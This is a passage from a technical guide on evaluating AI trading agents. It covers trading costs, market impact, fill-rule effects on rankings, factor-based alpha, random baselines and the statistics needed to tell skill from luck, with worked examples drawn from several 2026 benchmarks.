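The agent could instead refuse to pay more than $100.10. It would then get 300 shares at once, while its order for the last 100 waited in the book. Waiting orders save on fees, but they tend to fill when the trade will turn out badly, a problem known as adverse selection. If good news comes out, the price rises and the agent's order never fills, but if bad news comes out, someone sells to the agent right away and the price keeps falling. Nof1 listed adverse selection among its reasons for using real money in Alpha Arena. A simulator that fills every waiting order as soon as the price touches it will fill too many, because on a real exchange other orders at the same price may be ahead in the queue, and the price may recover before the agent's turn comes.

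The harness also has to show the agent which orders are still pending. *LiveMACE* (2026), a benchmark of trading agents, describes a run in which the agent's position didn't update after a trade. The agent assumed the order was delayed and sent it again several times, which corrupted the rest of the run. On a real exchange, it could have ended up with several times the position it wanted.

Thinking also takes time, and the price moves in the meantime. *Agents Are Not Algorithms* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning and the speed of the market. Extra reasoning helped agents judge which offers to accept, but they also tried to accept offers that had already expired and got stuck with positions they couldn't sell in time. A backtest that pauses the market while the model thinks can't detect this problem. The agents became competitive with a fixed algorithm when the model only judged the offers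 and ordinary code handled the calculations and the selling.

### The costs of one Bitcoin trade

In Alpha Arena, Claude held a Bitcoin position of about $67,000 on an account of about $10,300. The table shows how much of the profit was left after costs, assuming Hyperliquid's current taker fee of 0.045% and a sale at exactly the $111,000 target.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain measured from the price in the prompt | 0.62 × ($111,000 − $107,982.50) | $1,871 |
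| Slippage on the purchase | 0.62 × $43.50 | −$27 |
| Gain before fees | 0.62 × ($111,000 − $108,026) | $1,844 |
| Fees | 0.045% of $66,976 and of $68,820 | −$61 |
| Funding | 15 hourly payments of 56 to 86 cents | about −$10 |
| Net profit | | about $1,773 |

The funding estimate uses the rates in Claude's first and last prompts, 0.00083% and 0.00125% an hour.

These costs totaled about $98, or 0.15% of the position. That is small compared with a 2.8% price rise, but if Claude had tried to take a quick gain of 0.1%, it would have lost money even with a correct prediction.

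Costs also make losing trades worse. If the price had fallen to Claude's planned exit, the loss would have been $1,032 plus about $60 in fees, almost 10% more than the $997 Claude had planned for. If that exit order had failed and the price had fallen to the liquidation price, 3.8% below entry, Claude would have lost about $2,513, a quarter of the account.

A simulator needs the exchange's own liquidation rules to close positions at the right price. DXRG's simulator liquidated positions too late because it used a placeholder of 0.4% for the minimum deposit, as Barton and colleagues disclose. Hyperliquid's minimum for Claude's trade is 1.25%, so the placeholder would have put the liquidation price at about $103,040 instead of $103,972.

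### How overtrading uses up an account

Suppose an agent with $10,000 makes 238 round trips (a purchase and a sale) of $10,000 each. At Hyperliquid's fee of 0.045% per side, each round trip costs $9, so the agent pays $2,142 in total, more than a fifth of its account. Hyperliquid lowers the fee to 0.04% for accounts that trade more than $5 million in 14 days. The agent's trades add up to $4.76 million, so it wouldn't get the discount even if it made them all within two weeks.

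An agent like this can have some skill and still lose money. If its trades gained an average of 0.05% before fees, it would earn $1,190, but fees would turn that into a $952 loss. With maker orders, the fees would be only $714, but some orders would never fill.

Agents can lose money even before fees. Between June 8 and July 26, 2026, DXRG's second fleet lost $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after a fee of 5.5 basis points per side. The $69,000 in fees implies about $125 million of trading, most of it simulated. The simulator didn't charge for slippage, which would have added about $12,500 to the loss for each basis point.

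DXRG changed its fee twice during the test, from 4.5 to 14.5 and then to 5.5 basis points, so Barton and colleagues recalculated all results at the last rate. Testers should always recalculate results at a single rate when fees change during a test. Otherwise an agent can seem to improve just because trading became cheaper.

### Why a $10,000 result says little about $100 million

A flat fee treats small and large orders alike. *Agent4Crypto* (2026), for example, tests cryptocurrency agents with $1 million each and charges 0.1% of every trade, whatever its size. Real costs rise with size because larger orders use up more of the available offers. A common rule of thumb for this is

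impact ≈ σ × √(*Q* / *V*)

where σ is the asset's daily volatility, *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the asset's daily trading volume. Suppose a coin has a daily volatility of 3% and a trading volume of $1 billion a day. A $10,000 order moves the price by about 1 basis point, which costs the trader about $1. A $100 million order moves it by about 95 basis points, which costs about $950,000. The order is 10,000 times larger, but the cost is a million times larger.

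Wang uses this rule in rta-bench-1. Each order costs 5 basis points, plus a tenth of the gap between the previous close and the opening price, plus the impact. No order may exceed 1% of the stock's daily volume. If a stock closes at $100 and opens at $102, the first two parts add up to 25 basis points. A $10,000 order in a large company's stock adds less than 1 basis point of impact, so the impact term hardly affects the benchmark's $100,000 accounts.

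The rule also gives a limit on how much money a strategy can handle. Suppose an agent's trades in this coin earn 50 basis points before costs, and fees take 9, leaving 41. Let *e* be this remaining edge. The agent pays for impact when it buys and again when it sells:

profit per round trip = *Q* × (*e* − 2σ√(*Q* / *V*))

The profit reaches zero when *Q* = *V* × (*e* / 2σ)², which is about $4.7 million here. The most profitable size is four ninths of that, about $2.1 million, where a round trip earns about $2,800. At $100 million, each round trip would lose almost 1.5%, even though the agent's predictions are equally good at every size.

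These numbers are rough because the rule is approximate and the right multiplier differs between markets. Still, size quickly becomes a problem. If Claude had managed $100 million and taken the same risk on this trade, it would have needed a position of about 6,040 Bitcoin, worth some $650 million, or 24% of all the Bitcoin contracts open on Hyperliquid at the time.

Testers can estimate a larger account's trading costs without risking more money. If they save the order book at each decision, they can calculate the price at which an order 10 or 100 times larger would have filled. This method still underestimates the costs, because other traders would react to such an order.

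### The same agents ranked under different fill rules

If costs reduced every agent's returns equally, a crude simulator would still rank the agents correctly, even though it got their returns wrong. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested whether this is true by running twelve trading policies on identical price paths under six sets of fill rules. In five of the policies, a language model gave each asset a score between −1 and 1, and shared code turned the scores into positions. The other seven were simple strategies, such as buying and holding or allocating money at random.

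Xue's main experiment used only synthetic prices, generated for calm, highly volatile and jumpy markets with two assets each. Every policy made 12 decisions on each of ten price paths per market type. The near-ideal setting filled orders immediately and completely. The default setting delayed each order by one time step, added charges for volatility and impact, and could fill an order only partly or reject it. The other four settings added a wider spread, a longer delay, a tighter limit on order size, or all three.

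The ranking changed most in the volatile market. The table ranks the policies by their average Sharpe ratio there.

| Policy | Rank with near-ideal fills | Rank with default fills |
|---|---|---|
| Risk parity (more money in calmer assets) | 1 | 6 |
| Buy and hold | 2 | 3 |
| Momentum (buys recent winners) | 3 | 9 |
| Minimum variance | 4 | 8 |
| Random allocation | 5 | 10 |
| GLM-5 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 5 |
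| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 7 |
| Signal-weighted allocation | 11 | 11 |
| Mean reversion (buys recent losers) | 12 | 12 |

Random allocation beat all five language models with near-ideal fills but lost to all of them with the default fills. Of the 66 pairs formed by the twelve policies, 26 switched order in the volatile market, compared with 6 in the calm one. Xue reports this as Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, which was 0.21 in the volatile market and 0.82 in the calm one. With only ten paths per market, the uncertainty ranges of these two values overlap slightly.

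The rankings changed partly because the scores were close together. With near-ideal fills, the top ten Sharpe ratios lay between 7.7 and 11.1 and their margins of error overlapped heavily, so small changes could reorder them. The Sharpe ratio is also unstable over 12 steps, because delaying one order can change a few returns and therefore the measured volatility. When Xue ranked the policies by total return instead, only 10 pairs switched order.

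Trading frequency also mattered, because most of the simple strategies rebalanced at every step and so paid the extra costs more often. Some language models did better with worse fills. DeepSeek's return rose from 5.0% to 7.6%, possibly because the default setting blocked some of its unnecessary trades. The cap on order size had no effect, because orders from the $100,000 accounts never came near it.

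Xue says the experiment doesn't show whether language models trade better than simple strategies. The experiment also used conditions in which rankings change easily. For a fixed group of 11 policies in the volatile market, agreement rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten. When the seven simple strategies traded on real prices of eight funds and Bitcoin, agreement was between 0.71 and 0.90. So in a broader test, fill rules probably reorder close competitors more often than they reverse the whole ranking.

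Testers can't correct a ranking afterwards by subtracting each agent's estimated costs. In Xue's data, a policy's fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in how far its rank moved. It is better to rerun the whole contest under a second plausible set of fill rules and treat agents that swap places as tied.

### Does the agent earn back the cost of the model?

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. To break even, an agent has to earn this much after trading costs:

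break-even return = model cost / account size

Luo and colleagues measured how many tokens agents use when they trade options that expire the same day. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged about 6,900 input tokens and 3,400 output tokens per call. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* lists the July 2026 price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent using that many tokens would pay about 14 cents per decision.

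Running GPT-5.5 around the clock, with one decision every three minutes, would cost about $24,000 a year. An account of $10,000 would need a 240% return to cover that, while an account of $1 million would need 2.4%. The older lightweight model in McKinsey's comparison would cost about $1,000, still 10% of the smaller account. Deciding once a week with GPT-5.5 would cost $7 a year. Frequent decisions therefore require a large account, but a large account's orders move prices against it, which raises its trading costs.

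A larger account only helps if the agent's decisions make money. In *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool that traces an agent's profits and costs back to its individual decisions. They found no account size, trading frequency or agent design that made agents earn back their costs regardless of how good their decisions were. These factors only increased or reduced the value of the agent's timing. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed by choosing poor assets, while GLM-4.7 failed by buying and selling at the wrong times.

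Paying for more reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank the same 100 US stocks on 241 days in 2024, at both the lowest reasoning setting and the next one up. Each portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and shorted the ten lowest-ranked, paying 10 basis points per trade. In nine comparisons across three kinds of input, more reasoning never produced a reliable gain.

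The margins of error were wide, so a useful gain remains possible. The largest estimate was +6.2 basis points a day, with a range from −7.2 to +19.6. In a smaller test with three repeated runs, extra reasoning worsened DeepSeek's results by 9 basis points a day when company names were removed from the news.

The whole study cost only $415, and for GPT-5.6 Luna, a year of extra reasoning about price data cost 38 cents. At one decision a day, the main risk of extra reasoning is worse trades. Testers should start with the cheapest reasoning setting and move up only if repeated runs show a better return after costs.

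## Separating good choices from market exposure

A fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1% between January 2 and November 11, 2026. An agent that made 8% in those months made money, but its owner would have made more by holding the fund. In a falling market, an agent can look good just by holding few stocks. In Wang's replay of 2022, an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 1.4% while the fund lost 18.6%, but the agent made only four trades all year and held hardly any stocks.

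Both returns mostly reflect how much stock the agent held. To find out whether an agent chose well, testers have to estimate what someone with the same exposure would have earned without choosing anything.

### The one-factor regression

The usual method is to take the agent's return on each day and fit a straight line:

*R* − *F* = α + β × (*M* − *F*) + ε

Here *R* is the agent's return, *F* is the return on Treasury bills (short-term US government debt), and *M* is the market's return. The slope β is the agent's market exposure, and the intercept α is its average daily alpha. The residual ε is the part of each day's return that the other terms don't explain, and it averages zero.

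Suppose T-bills pay 3% over a year, the market returns 12.1%, and the agent's beta is 1.5. Market exposure alone would return 3% + 1.5 × (12.1% − 3%) = 16.65%. If the agent made 20%, its alpha is 3.35 percentage points. It beat the market by 7.9 points, but 4.55 of those points came from taking 1.5 times the market's risk.

Even the 3.35 points may be luck, because the standard error of alpha in Wang's typical run was 7.2 points a year. Alpha would have to reach about 14 points a year to be statistically significant.

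The regression also assumes that exposure stays constant, which is often wrong. Wang's agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, 2020, 14% at its low on March 23, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A single beta can't capture this shift from high exposure during the crash to low exposure during the recovery, so much of the loss from bad timing ends up in alpha. An agent that picked good stocks can therefore still have a negative alpha because it timed the market badly.

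### Adding size, growth and momentum

If technology stocks beat the rest of the market, an agent that buys only technology stocks will probably have a positive alpha in the one-factor regression. Testers can correct for this by adding more factors, each with its own slope. Wang used four:

- **Market:** the S&P 500 fund minus T-bills
- **Size:** small companies minus the S&P 500 fund
- **Growth:** the Nasdaq 100 index minus the S&P 500 fund
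- **Momentum:** the third of the stocks with the best past returns minus the third with the worst, measured from six months to one month earlier

The table continues the example with invented factor returns. Adding factors usually changes the market beta, but here it stays at 1.5 for simplicity.

| Part of the return | Exposure | Factor return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-bills | | | 3.00% |
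| Market | 1.5 | 9.1% | 13.65% |
| Growth | 0.4 | 6% | 2.40% |
| Momentum | 0.3 | 3% | 0.90% |
| Size | −0.2 | 1% | −0.20% |
| Alpha | | | 0.25% |
| Total | | | 20.00% |

Almost all of the alpha is gone. The agent may have bought growth stocks deliberately and been right about them, but its owner could have made the same bet with a cheap Nasdaq fund. One good year for growth stocks also doesn't show that the agent can pick the right time to buy them.

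### What exposure explained in 91 runs

Wang's 91 runs of six models on rta-bench-1 covered the 2026 rally, the 2022 bear market, and the 2020 crash and rebound. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents' choices probably added nothing and may have lost money.

In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the return, but Wang calculates this share by adding up the sizes of the parts and ignoring their signs, so it isn't a share of the profit. If exposure earned 7 points and alpha lost 2, exposure would account for 7/9 of the total, or 78%, while the profit would be 5 points.

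The same exposure can help in one year and hurt in another. Most agents leaned away from growth stocks in both 2022 and 2026. This saved them money in 2022, when the Nasdaq 100 fell by about a third, and earned them little in 2026.

The models were small to mid-size, ranging from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had no tools or long-term memory, and saw only public prices and headlines. The paper's only author built the software it tests. The results are good evidence that simple agents like these don't have a large edge, but larger models or agents with private data could do better.

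### Portfolios that anyone could have held

Comparing the agent's return with those of simple portfolios is easier to understand than a regression. A comparison with cash shows whether taking risk paid off at all, and a comparison with a buy-and-hold index fund shows whether the owner needed an agent. Comparing the agent with an equal-weight portfolio of the permitted assets shows how much of the return came from the list of assets. A comparison with a trend rule, which buys stocks that have been rising, shows whether a few lines of code would have done as well.

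The table shows the returns in rta-bench-1. The models' returns are averages over blind runs.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Equal weights in the 56 stocks | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
| Trend rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
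| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |

Sonnet earned 25.4% in 2020, more than the S&P 500 fund. Holding all 56 stocks in equal amounts would have earned 40.1%. Both Sonnet and that portfolio benefited from hindsight in the stock list.

The trend rule made more money than every agent in 2026 and 2020, because it held winners for months. In 2022, five of the six models did better than the rule. The rule was the most profitable of five textbook rules that Wang tried. The other four returned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, and four of the models beat all of them. Testers should therefore choose their comparison rule before they see any results. Wang reports only the trend rule's returns, but testers should also run the regression on them, because a trend rule can profit from exposure too.

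### Replacing each choice with a random one

A year of trading produces only one total return but can include hundreds of decisions. Wang scored each purchase by how much the stock beat the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days, starting from the price at which the order filled. Wang reversed the sign for sales.

This score still rewards an agent for being in the right sector. If an agent buys a chip company that beats the fund by 3 points, while other technology stocks beat the fund by 2.8 points on average, nearly all of the gain over the fund came from the sector. So Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and the direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill at picking stocks would, on average, land at the 50th percentile of these random versions.

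The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. Seven were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with about 4.6 expected in each group by chance. The 9,101 purchases and sales had an average score of −0.10%, and half scored above zero.

The S&P 500 fund is a poor benchmark for this stock list because most stocks on the list did well. After 20 trading days, the stocks the agents bought had beaten the fund by 1.01%, and the stocks they sold had beaten it by 0.94%. Comparing only the purchases with the fund would make the agents look skilled, even though their choices of which stocks to buy and which to sell added almost nothing.

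A tester should draw random portfolios from the same list of stocks the agent trades, because a biased list can raise returns even for random choices. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) describes ten random strategies that traded from 2001 through 2006 using the stocks that were in the S&P 500 at the end of that period. Because of survivorship bias, they earned 9.1% a year on average and easily beat the index.

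The random portfolios should also hold as many stocks as the agent's, in the same proportions. In *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing* (2024), most random equal-weight portfolios beat an index that gives larger companies more weight, and portfolios with fewer stocks had more widely spread results. When Wang matched whole portfolios this way, the agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile against stocks from the same sector and the 55th against stocks from any sector, so the agents' choice of sectors may have helped slightly.

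This method can't detect timing skill, since the random versions trade on the same days as the agent. It should supplement the regression.

### Did the headlines help?

Comparing an agent's choices with random ones shows whether its decisions were good, but not whether it used its information well. To test how the agents used news, Wang reran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without headlines, then with each stock's headlines swapped for another stock's. Swapping the headlines keeps the amount and style of the news the same but makes it useless for choosing stocks.

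Neither change had a measurable effect on returns. Compared with normal runs, the average return was 0.3 points lower without headlines (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7) and 2.2 points lower with the wrong headlines (−5.3 to +1.1). These intervals are consistent with a modest benefit from the news, but not with a large one.

The agents responded to the headlines, buying 7.9% of the available stocks with good news about earnings or company forecasts but only 1.6% of those with no good news. But a stock's news score had almost no relation to its return over the next five days (rank correlation 0.004), probably because opening prices already reflected most of the news.

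The agents' stated reasons for a trade can therefore be misleading. They sold 31.4% of their holdings that had recent bad news, which looks like a reaction to the news. When Wang hid the headlines, they still sold 31.2% of such holdings, presumably in response to prices.

### A similar result on Chinese stocks

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested larger models in a different market with their benchmark, KTD-Fin. Ten leading models traded stocks in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. The harness hid names and dates and provided no news.

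Zhu and colleagues calculated exposure from the agents' holdings rather than estimating it from their returns. For each day, they ran a regression across all the stocks to estimate the returns to the market and to nine style factors, such as momentum and volatility. The rest of each stock's return was specific to that stock. An agent's selection alpha is the sum of these stock-specific returns, weighted by how much of each stock it held. Since the exposures can change every day, this method handles changes in strategy better than a regression with a single beta.

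The table shows five of the ten models. The total return comes from the median run. The other columns are sums of daily returns without compounding, averaged over runs, so they don't add up to the total return.

| | Total return | From the market | From styles | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8% | 29.2% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 11.8% | −14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0% | 16.6% | 0.2% |
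| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 29.5% | 17.5% | −13.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1% | 22.0% | −77.8% |

Holding the index returned 36.9%, and five of the ten agents beat it. But nine had a negative selection alpha, and Claude's was practically zero. Qwen's large lead over Claude came from market and style exposure rather than better stock picks. Kimi had similar exposures to the leaders and still lost money.

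The alphas seem to be measured after trading costs, since the parts add up to roughly the returns after costs. This matters because some agents traded constantly. At an average cost of 0.1% per trade, Kimi would have lost about 19 points to costs over the test, and Claude about 7. Claude may therefore have picked slightly better stocks than its alpha suggests, but costs explain only about a quarter of Kimi's shortfall.

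*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) also found that costs can erase an apparent edge. Four models developed stock-picking signals for Chinese shares, and portfolios based on these signals beat their index by 6.6% to 10.1% a year before costs. After costs, the range was −0.5% to 1.7%, and part of that came from style exposure.

Several people on the KTD-Fin team work at Stepfun, which developed Step-3.5-Flash. That model trailed the index, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism. A bigger weakness is that Zhu and colleagues don't report whether any of the alphas were statistically significant.

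*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) did find evidence of skill. The 20 US stocks that an AI agent rated highest had a statistically significant alpha of 0.184% a day in 2025–2026, after adjustment for six factors. That is about 46% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 83%. Even 9% a year would be very valuable, but an edge this large needs confirmation in another period.

### How an agent can lose 43% with an alpha of 278%

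The DeepSeek agent in the 2025 crypto backtest by Yu and colleagues lost 43% of its money despite an alpha of 278%, most likely because alpha ignores compounding. A simple approximation shows how large this effect can be. Compound growth falls short of the average return by roughly half the variance, which is the square of the volatility:

compound growth ≈ average return − ½ × volatility²

Compound growth here is the natural logarithm of the final value divided by the starting value. Suppose a strategy has an average return of 20% a year and a volatility of 40%. Subtracting half the variance, which is 8%, leaves compound growth of about 12%. Leverage of 3 raises the average return to 60%, but it also raises the volatility to 120% and half the variance to 72%. Compound growth falls to −12%, even though the strategy's alpha has tripled. *Neural Network-Driven Volatility Drag Mitigation under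 Aggressive Leverage* (2026) calls this reduction "volatility drag" and notes that doubling the leverage quadruples it.

The DeepSeek agent lost 43.3%, which is a continuously compounded return of −57%. Its volatility was 261%, so half its variance was ½ × 2.61² = 3.41, or 341%. Adding the two gives an average return of about 284%. Bitcoin's average return that year was close to zero by the same calculation, so market exposure explained little of the agent's average return, and nearly all of it counted as alpha.

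This is a reconstruction, because Yu and colleagues say they used Jensen's alpha, the intercept of the one-factor regression, with Bitcoin as the market, but don't give their formula. The approximation is also rough at such high volatility, though it comes close to the reported 278%.

The agent's reported Sharpe ratio was −0.22, which equals its compound growth of −57% divided by its volatility. Dividing its average return of 284% by the same volatility would give about +1.1. The two measures probably have opposite signs because one uses compound growth and the other uses average returns.

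The alpha is also very uncertain. With one year of data and a volatility of 261%, its standard error could be as large as 261 percentage points, so even an alpha of 278% could easily be luck.

Testers should report alpha with the compound return and the maximum drawdown. They should also divide alpha by the volatility of the returns that exposure doesn't explain. Doubling every position doubles an agent's alpha but leaves this ratio unchanged, so an agent can't improve the ratio just by borrowing more.

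## How many days and runs it takes to tell skill from luck

Luck makes an agent's trading result differ from its true long-run performance, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. It is large in trading because daily gains and losses are many times bigger than any realistic daily edge.

### The error of a Sharpe ratio

Suppose an account has *n* independent returns with a standard deviation of σ. Their average has a standard error of σ/√*n*. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, so its standard error is about 1/√*n*. Because σ is an estimate too, the full error is slightly larger. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the formula, which Lopez de Prado (2017) gives in this form for normally distributed returns:

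standard error = √((1 + SR²/2) / *n*)

Here SR is the ratio per observation, such as per day. For an annual ratio measured over *T* years with *q* returns a year, the formula becomes

standard error = √((1 + SR²/(2*q*)) / *T*)

With daily stock returns, *q* is 252 and the SR² term almost disappears, which leaves an error of about 1/√*T*. The error therefore depends on how long the test lasts, and measuring the same account every minute instead of every day barely reduces it.

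After one year, the standard error is about 1, so a 95% interval is about 3.9 wide. Wang estimated the interval for each of 26 stock-trading runs by resampling its actual returns, and the median width was also 3.9.

Testers usually call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens to a trader without skill 5% of the time. They also want enough power, the chance that a skilled agent passes. For 80% power, the agent's true Sharpe ratio (SR) must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors above zero, so the test has to last (2.8 / SR)² years.

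| True annual Sharpe ratio | Length of test for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 years |
| 1 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2 years |
| 3 | 10 months |
| 5 | 4 months |

For comparison, *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.85 for an S&P 500 fund from 2017 through 2025. Even with nine years of data, the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 1.53.

A 17-day crypto contest lasts 0.047 years, so the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over it is 4.6, and a ratio has to exceed 9.1 to be significant. An account with a volatility of 100% a year would have to gain about 37% in the 17 days to reach a ratio of 8, which still wouldn't be significant. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, an agent would need a true ratio of about 13, some 15 times that of the S&P 500 fund.

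These numbers assume that returns are independent and normally distributed, and real errors are often larger. If the correlation between one day's return and the next is 0.1, the error in the average return is about 10% larger. Lo also warns that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 doesn't generally give the correct annual ratio.

Rare large losses also increase the standard error. An agent might collect small gains from near-certain bets and occasionally lose a lot. If its Sharpe ratio is 3 over a year of daily crypto returns, with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 13, the ratio's standard error is about 1.18, compared with 1.01 for normally distributed returns. The bigger danger is that the large loss may not have happened yet. The measured returns then look steady, and no formula applied to them will reveal the risk.

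### Picking the winner

Reports on an arena tend to focus on the model in first place, which is there partly by luck. Among six independent traders without skill, the best result will on average be about 1.3 standard errors above the group's true mean, and among 32 it will be about 2.1 above.

Over a year, the best of six unskilled traders would typically have a Sharpe ratio of 1.3, and the best of 32 would have 2.1. Over 17 days, the ratios are about 6 and 9.7. The ordinary significance test requires 9.1 over 17 days, so the best of 32 would typically pass. This happens because the test assumes that the tester picked the trader before seeing the results.

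Models in the same arena often hold the same coins, so their returns are correlated. If the correlation between every pair of accounts is 0.75, the best of six finishes only about 0.65 standard errors above the group's average. But the average then depends heavily on the market, so a rally can make all six look skilled.

Simulating random traders, as Ross did for Alpha Arena, accounts for these complications better than a formula does. About 10% of the simulated traders matched the leader at mid-contest. But the contest had six models, and the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The models held overlapping positions, which probably lowers this chance somewhat, but the lead was still unremarkable.

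Choosing when to check the results can make luck look like skill, just as picking the winner from several accounts can. If a tester checks an unskilled account for significance ten times at regular intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single check. Testers should fix the end date before the contest starts.

One current contest includes a comparison with random players in its leaderboard. According to their post, *Can AI beat the market?*, the organizers simulated 20,000 random players for each of four assets, with the same fees as the contestants. They used the results to set a "luck ceiling" and don't count returns below it as evidence of skill. The contest runs for 122 days, until December 24, 2026, and bans leverage so that nobody can win by using it to make larger bets.

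A return above the ceiling isn't proof of skill either. If the ceiling were the 95th percentile of the random players' returns, about five of every 100 unskilled contestants would beat it.

The organizers also ran 13 well-known trading rules on data from January onward. The rule that came first on Nvidia, with a gain of 43%, came 12th on Bitcoin, with a loss of 25%. They conclude that whether a rule works depends on the character of the market. That may be true, but luck alone would also produce different winners on different assets.

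### Counting every attempt

An agent that searches for trading strategies can try a hundred of them before anyone sees a result. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this. It compares the best strategy with what the luckiest of *N* worthless strategies would achieve, instead of with zero:

threshold = *s* × [0.42 × *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.58 × *z*(1 − 1/(2.72*N*))]

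Here *s* is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the attempts, and *z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. If returns are roughly normal, the deflated Sharpe ratio is

DSR = Φ((SR − threshold) × √*T*)

where Φ turns a number of standard errors into a probability. A strategy passes if its DSR is at least 0.95.

Gencay, an independent researcher, applied this to strategies that language models had designed. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 composed 100 strategies for US stocks and tested them on data from 2017 through 2021. The system recorded all 102 attempts, including comparison strategies. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, using RSI and trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

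For 102 attempts, the expression in square brackets is about 2.54. The threshold was 1.21, so the attempts' ratios must have had a standard deviation of about 0.48. The best ratio was 0.48 above the threshold. Multiplying that difference by √5 for the five years gives 1.07 standard errors, or a DSR of 0.86, so the strategy failed.

Without the correction, the same strategy would have been 3.8 standard errors above zero and passed easily. It would also have passed if the model had found it within about 25 attempts with the same spread.

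On data from 2022 through 2025, which the search had never used, the strategy's ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% over those four years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%.

None of the strategies that language models discovered in Gencay's experiments passed. The ratio of Claude Sonnet 5's best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33 on the later data. In five shorter searches, GPT-4.1 found strategies that all gained between 26% and 33% later, but their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29. A later profit alone proves little, since even a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over nine years in a separate test on 39 funds covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies.

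The S&P 500 fund and an equal-weight portfolio of the 39 funds both passed the nine-year test, with ratios significantly above zero. Gencay also ran his own trading system through the same tests and reported that it lost 13% on gold while gold gained 257%, which suggests he did not tilt the tests in his favor.

Still, failing these tests doesn't show that a strategy is worthless. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 will usually fail a four-year test, because the standard error is 0.5. A well-documented trend-following strategy earned 55% over the nine years, but its result wasn't statistically significant. The searches also used only price and volume data, and GPT-4.1 is well behind today's models.

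Accounting for the number of attempts doesn't catch a strategy that uses future information. Gencay planted a strategy that could see the next day's returns. Its ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and its DSR was 1.00. It passed because it did predict returns, using information that no trader could have had. A ratio above 30 would look suspicious, but a smaller leak could go unnoticed, so testers need the leak checks as well.

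The correction also works only if every attempt is counted. Gencay's system records attempts automatically, but most trading agents, like DXRG's, go through many versions before their official test. Each version counts as an attempt if the developer chose among them by their returns. The threshold rises slowly with the number of attempts, though, and with the same spread, 10,000 attempts require a ratio only about 1.5 times as high as 100 attempts do.

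Passing a test at the 5% level doesn't mean that an agent has a 95% chance of being skilled. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list this mistake among five common errors in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents have skill, and a test passes 80% of skilled agents (its power) and 5% of unskilled ones. Then 40 skilled agents and about 48 unskilled ones pass, so more than half of the agents that pass have no skill. If the test had less power, that share would be higher.

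### Running the same model again

Random variation in a model's answers adds a second kind of luck. Across 54 pairs, Wang's runs with different random seeds differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, and the result for the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from a single blind run.

Even with the same seed, returns differed by an average of 5.4 points across 24 pairs of runs, although small code changes between the runs may have contributed.

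An average difference of 5.2 points implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, if they are roughly normally distributed. To detect a true gap of *d* points between two models with 80% power, a tester then needs this many runs of each:

runs per model = 2 × (2.8 × 4.6 / *d*)²

Confirming a gap of 8.7 points between two models takes about five runs of each, and confirming a gap of 3 points takes 37. Sonnet finished 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, and a gap that small would take about 3,700 runs of each to confirm.

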